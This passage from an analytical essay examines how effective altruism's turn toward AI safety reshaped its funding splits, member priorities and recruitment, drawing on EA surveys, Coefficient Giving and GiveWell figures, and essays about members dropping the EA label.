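Another risk is that anger turns violent. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a campaign group, which condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, over a recording in which he talked about burning down AI companies' offices. Sherman said he regretted the words. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something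 better to do, and that decades of climate campaigning have led to less violence than one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. That is reassuring about movements in general, but a small group of campaigners would still have little control over who joins.

A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. McCoy could take this as proof that the cause needs allies, and Leicht as a sign that those allies would give up demands about existential risk first.

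## What the move into AI did to effective altruism

Effective altruism supplied AI safety with people and money that might otherwise have gone to the movement's older causes. Global health has lost less money than many members feared. Animal welfare gets far less money than members say it should. Nobody knows how many people either cause has lost to AI.

### How members rank the causes

In the 2024 EA Survey, about 70 per cent of some 1,850 respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about 70 per cent rated global health and poverty that highly. Ballan reports 62 per cent for biosecurity and 19 per cent for mental health. Respondents were more divided on animal welfare, which received many top ratings but also many low ones.

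Global health was well ahead of every other cause in 2015. AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the survey first included them.

People who are more involved in effective altruism tend to care more about AI. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, grouped the 2022 respondents by how engaged they said they were. Among the highly engaged, 47 per cent gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes such as AI risk, and 13 per cent only to near-term ones such as global poverty. Among the less engaged, 26 per cent gave it only to longtermist causes and 31 per cent only to near-term ones. Involvement may change people's minds, or people who worry about AI may find more in the movement to get involved in.

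Some members did change their minds. *Have EA priorities changed over time* compares the same people's answers from different years up to 2017. It found that 19.6 per cent of them had raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 3.8 per cent had lowered it. The percentages fit a sample of 184, which would mean that about 36 people moved towards AI and seven moved away.

The surveys miss people who have left. AI safety workers who no longer call themselves effective altruists have little reason to fill in a survey for the movement, and the same is true of malaria donors who got tired of hearing about AI. The results understate how far the movement's people have shifted towards AI if many of these AI safety workers have stopped answering, and overstate it if many of the malaria donors have.

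### Where the money goes

Moore (2026) estimates in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that organisations promoting effective giving directed about $2 billion to charities in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. The table compares the 2025 split with the split that people in the movement wanted. The leaders in the table are 25 people Rethink Priorities surveyed at a coordination meeting in 2024.

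| | Members' ideal | Highly engaged members' ideal | Leaders' ideal | Money in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term future and catastrophic risks | 35% | 39% | 45% | About 30% |
| Near-term help for people | 37% | 30% | 23% | About 50% (global health only) |
| Near-term help for animals | 24% | 26% | 24% | About 10% |

The columns leave out other causes. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked about all resources, including people's time, and Moore used Claude to help sort the money. But the gap for animals is too large to dismiss. If the money had been split the way members wanted, animals would have received about $490 million instead of about $200 million. Global health got a larger share than members or leaders wanted, perhaps because many people who give through GiveWell care about malaria and not about the rest of effective altruism.

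Spending on catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, rose from about $240 million in 2024 to $600 million in 2025. Spending on all other causes combined rose by about $440 million. GiveWell, which gives only to global health, roughly doubled the amount it directed. Most of the shift towards catastrophic risks came from Coefficient Giving, which spent about half its money on them. Excluding Coefficient, the share of spending that went to catastrophic risks fell from about 20 per cent to 10. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86 per cent of its 2025 money to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, but it is a much smaller funder.

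*Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) at first reported that AI and other long-term priorities were drawing funding away from global health. After readers pointed out missing grants, the author added them and withdrew the claim.

Money spent on AI can't buy bed nets, even when every budget is growing. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder more than tripled its giving to technical AI safety, from $46 million to $157 million, and made "some zero-sum budget decisions" between causes. Coefficient estimates that it saved more than 100,000 lives by committing a little over $1 billion through GiveWell over a decade. At that rate, the roughly $500 million it spent on catastrophic risks in 2025 could have saved about 50,000 lives. The real number would be lower, because the cheapest ways to save lives run out first.

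Global health has since received much more. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this a one-off surge. Coefficient did this mainly because it expects much more money for global health in future, some of it probably from people who got rich from AI. It also thought that AI, if all goes well, could make the world so wealthy that poor people would need less help later. To spend the extra money, Coefficient lowered its standard, raising the most it will pay to save a year of healthy life from $50 to about $100.

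### People who drop the label

In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, an effective altruist complains that many others now describe themselves only as people working on AI safety. The essayist thinks they believe the movement pointed them to the right problem and has nothing more to teach them. The essay opens with a partly fictional account of a retreat run by a local group that had taken a neutral name. Only three or four of about 25 guests were vegetarian or vegan, where the essayist would once have expected 70 per cent. After a talk on earning to give, guests asked basic questions, such as whether any charities work.

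The essayist fears that people will stop comparing causes. Someone who no longer asks whether AI matters more than factory farming will not notice if the answer changes. Comparison also matters within AI safety, because some work under that label, such as preventing petty scams, does little to reduce the risk of extinction. The essayist has met several people who had finished BlueDot's course and still seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk.

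The essayist also worries that people will lose touch with their general wish to do good. A person may seek influence in Washington to prevent a catastrophe, tone down their message to get it, and after a few years care mainly about keeping it. The essayist suggests regularly looking at the suffering of farm animals and explaining why one's own project matters more. One reader agreed with most of the essay but objected to using veganism as a test of goodness, because they considered it a very inefficient way to help. The reader blamed the problem on short AI timelines, which leave people feeling they have no time to check their assumptions.

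The retreat is partly invented, so it cannot show how common any of this is. But there is better evidence that interest in comparing causes has declined. By 2024, members' ratings of research on such comparisons had fallen to their lowest level. Leaders would have given this research 9.4 per cent of resources in 2019 and 5.5 per cent in 2024, and they ranked philosophical training last among the skills they wanted to recruit. However, Rethink Priorities has started a fund that divides donations between causes, which Moore calls the first of its kind.

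Many leaders want AI safety to be more separate from effective altruism. The 25 surveyed in 2024 strongly agreed that AI safety work should include many more people who are not effective altruists. They also favoured separate student groups at top universities and wanted most publicity about AI to leave out effective altruist ideas. They were less keen on making AI the main message of effective altruism, and slightly more of them opposed than supported promoting AI safety above the movement's other ideas.

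People working in AI safety have obvious reasons to want this separation. A congressional aide who needs advice on chip exports may not want to defend Bankman-Fried or shrimp welfare as well, especially since the Trump administration began attacking the movement by name. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says the label has "a lot of baggage" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He still shares the movement's goal, and Coefficient still funds many of its organisations.

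Olvera thinks AI safety is becoming a movement of its own, which many people join because they care about AI. Effective altruism could benefit from this separation, since the public might again associate it with malaria nets. Olvera accepts that people don't have to advertise where their ideas came from, but objects when former members disparage effective altruism. Critics can easily trace AI safety back to effective altruism, so those former members may also damage their own work.

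### The case for switching

If AI is as dangerous as many effective altruists believe, people who moved to it from global health did what the movement had asked of them. They compared problems and went where they thought they could do the most good. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* describes how the charity's ranking, which began with global poverty in 2009, has since "shifted dramatically". Berger also changed his mind. He used to run Coefficient's global health grants and doubted that AI work was as important as his colleagues thought. He now says that people who expected AGI soon have predicted progress much better than he did.

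Even a small effect on AI risk would justify the move. If each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count of the field had instead earned $200,000 a year and given a tenth of it to malaria charities, at about $5,000 a life, each would have saved four people a year, or 40 in ten years.

lives saved by donating = 1,100 × 40 = 44,000

reduction in extinction risk needed to match this = 44,000 ÷ 8 billion ≈ 1 in 180,000

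If ten years of their work lowers the chance of human extinction by more than that, they save more lives in expectation by working on AI. The threshold is so low that someone who thinks the danger is serious may find the choice easy.

But nobody can measure a change of one in 180,000, and the threshold assumes that the work helps. If safety researchers have mainly helped companies build AI sooner, the movement may have given up the chance to save 44,000 lives and increased the danger. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* thinks there is a good argument that AI would have developed much the same way without effective altruists, since companies' customers want models they can understand. In that case, the movement might have done more good by sticking to donations, malaria nets and freeing hens from cages.

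### What the other causes lost

An AI safety researcher is a loss to global health only if they would otherwise have worked on it or donated to it. Many had at least considered it. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* reports that 42 per cent of respondents had changed their main cause since joining effective altruism, and 57 per cent of those had started with global poverty. So roughly a quarter of all respondents had once put poverty first but no longer did. A few moved the other way. Of those who would choose global poverty if they could pick only one cause, 16 per cent had changed causes since joining, compared with 55 per cent of those who would choose the long-term future.

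A student who ranks malaria first and later switches to AI might never have worked on malaria anyway. Other people would never have joined effective altruism if it had ignored AI. Jamie E and Moss describe a survey in which nearly a third of members doubted that they would have joined if the movement had not included their favourite causes, though 57 per cent thought they probably would have. People who joined only because of AI took nothing away from the other causes, and some of them may now give to malaria charities.

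Even a real recruit to global health might have been easy to replace. The leaders surveyed in 2024 estimated how much money would make up for failing to hire their first choice.

| | If the second choice takes the job | If the job stays empty | Loss with the second choice, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior post | $89,000 | $272,000 | 33% |
| Senior post | $455,000 | $1,450,000 | 31% |

By these averages, an employer that loses its favourite candidate to AI but hires the runner-up loses about a third of what it would lose by hiring nobody. Suppose that 40 of every 100 AI safety workers had once preferred global health, and that half of those would have taken a job in it. The loss would then be:

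40 × 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 7 empty posts for every 100 people in AI safety

The 40 and the half are invented. The leaders also found the question hard. Most of them ran organisations that build the movement, so the people running a malaria charity might give very different answers.

The loss also depends on what the person was good at. The people surveyed in 2024 valued leadership well above most technical skills, and global health is short of leaders too. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) questions whether there will be enough good plans, and people able to carry them out, to use all the money that may be coming. Coefficient Giving offers $10 million to $50 million or more to funds that are ready to operate at scale, each with one manager responsible for solving a particular problem. Malaria charities probably lose little except donations when a machine-learning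 engineer leaves for AI safety, but someone who could have run one of these funds would be a much greater loss.

Global health charities can still recruit. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that its research team grew from 38 people to 79 in two years. Global health charities can also hire from hospitals, universities and large funders such as the Gates Foundation. Farm animal charities have fewer places to hire from, so they may suffer more when an experienced manager leaves for AI. There seems to be no count of their staff that would show how often such managers have left.

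### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers would need to follow the same people for years, including those who stop calling themselves effective altruists. The comparison up to 2017 shows that this is possible, but it recorded opinions rather than jobs and donations, which would show much more about what each cause gained or lost. AI safety workers could also say which other jobs they had turned down. Health and animal charities could report how often their first-choice candidates went into AI instead, and how well the people they hired performed.

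An experiment could test how much recruitment itself moves people from other causes into AI. 80,000 Hours can't advise everyone who applies, so it could choose by lottery among suitable applicants who currently favour global health or animal welfare, then compare the jobs and donations of those who got advice with those of the applicants who didn't. If the advised group went into AI much more often and gave less to its original causes, the difference between the groups would directly measure what those causes had lost.
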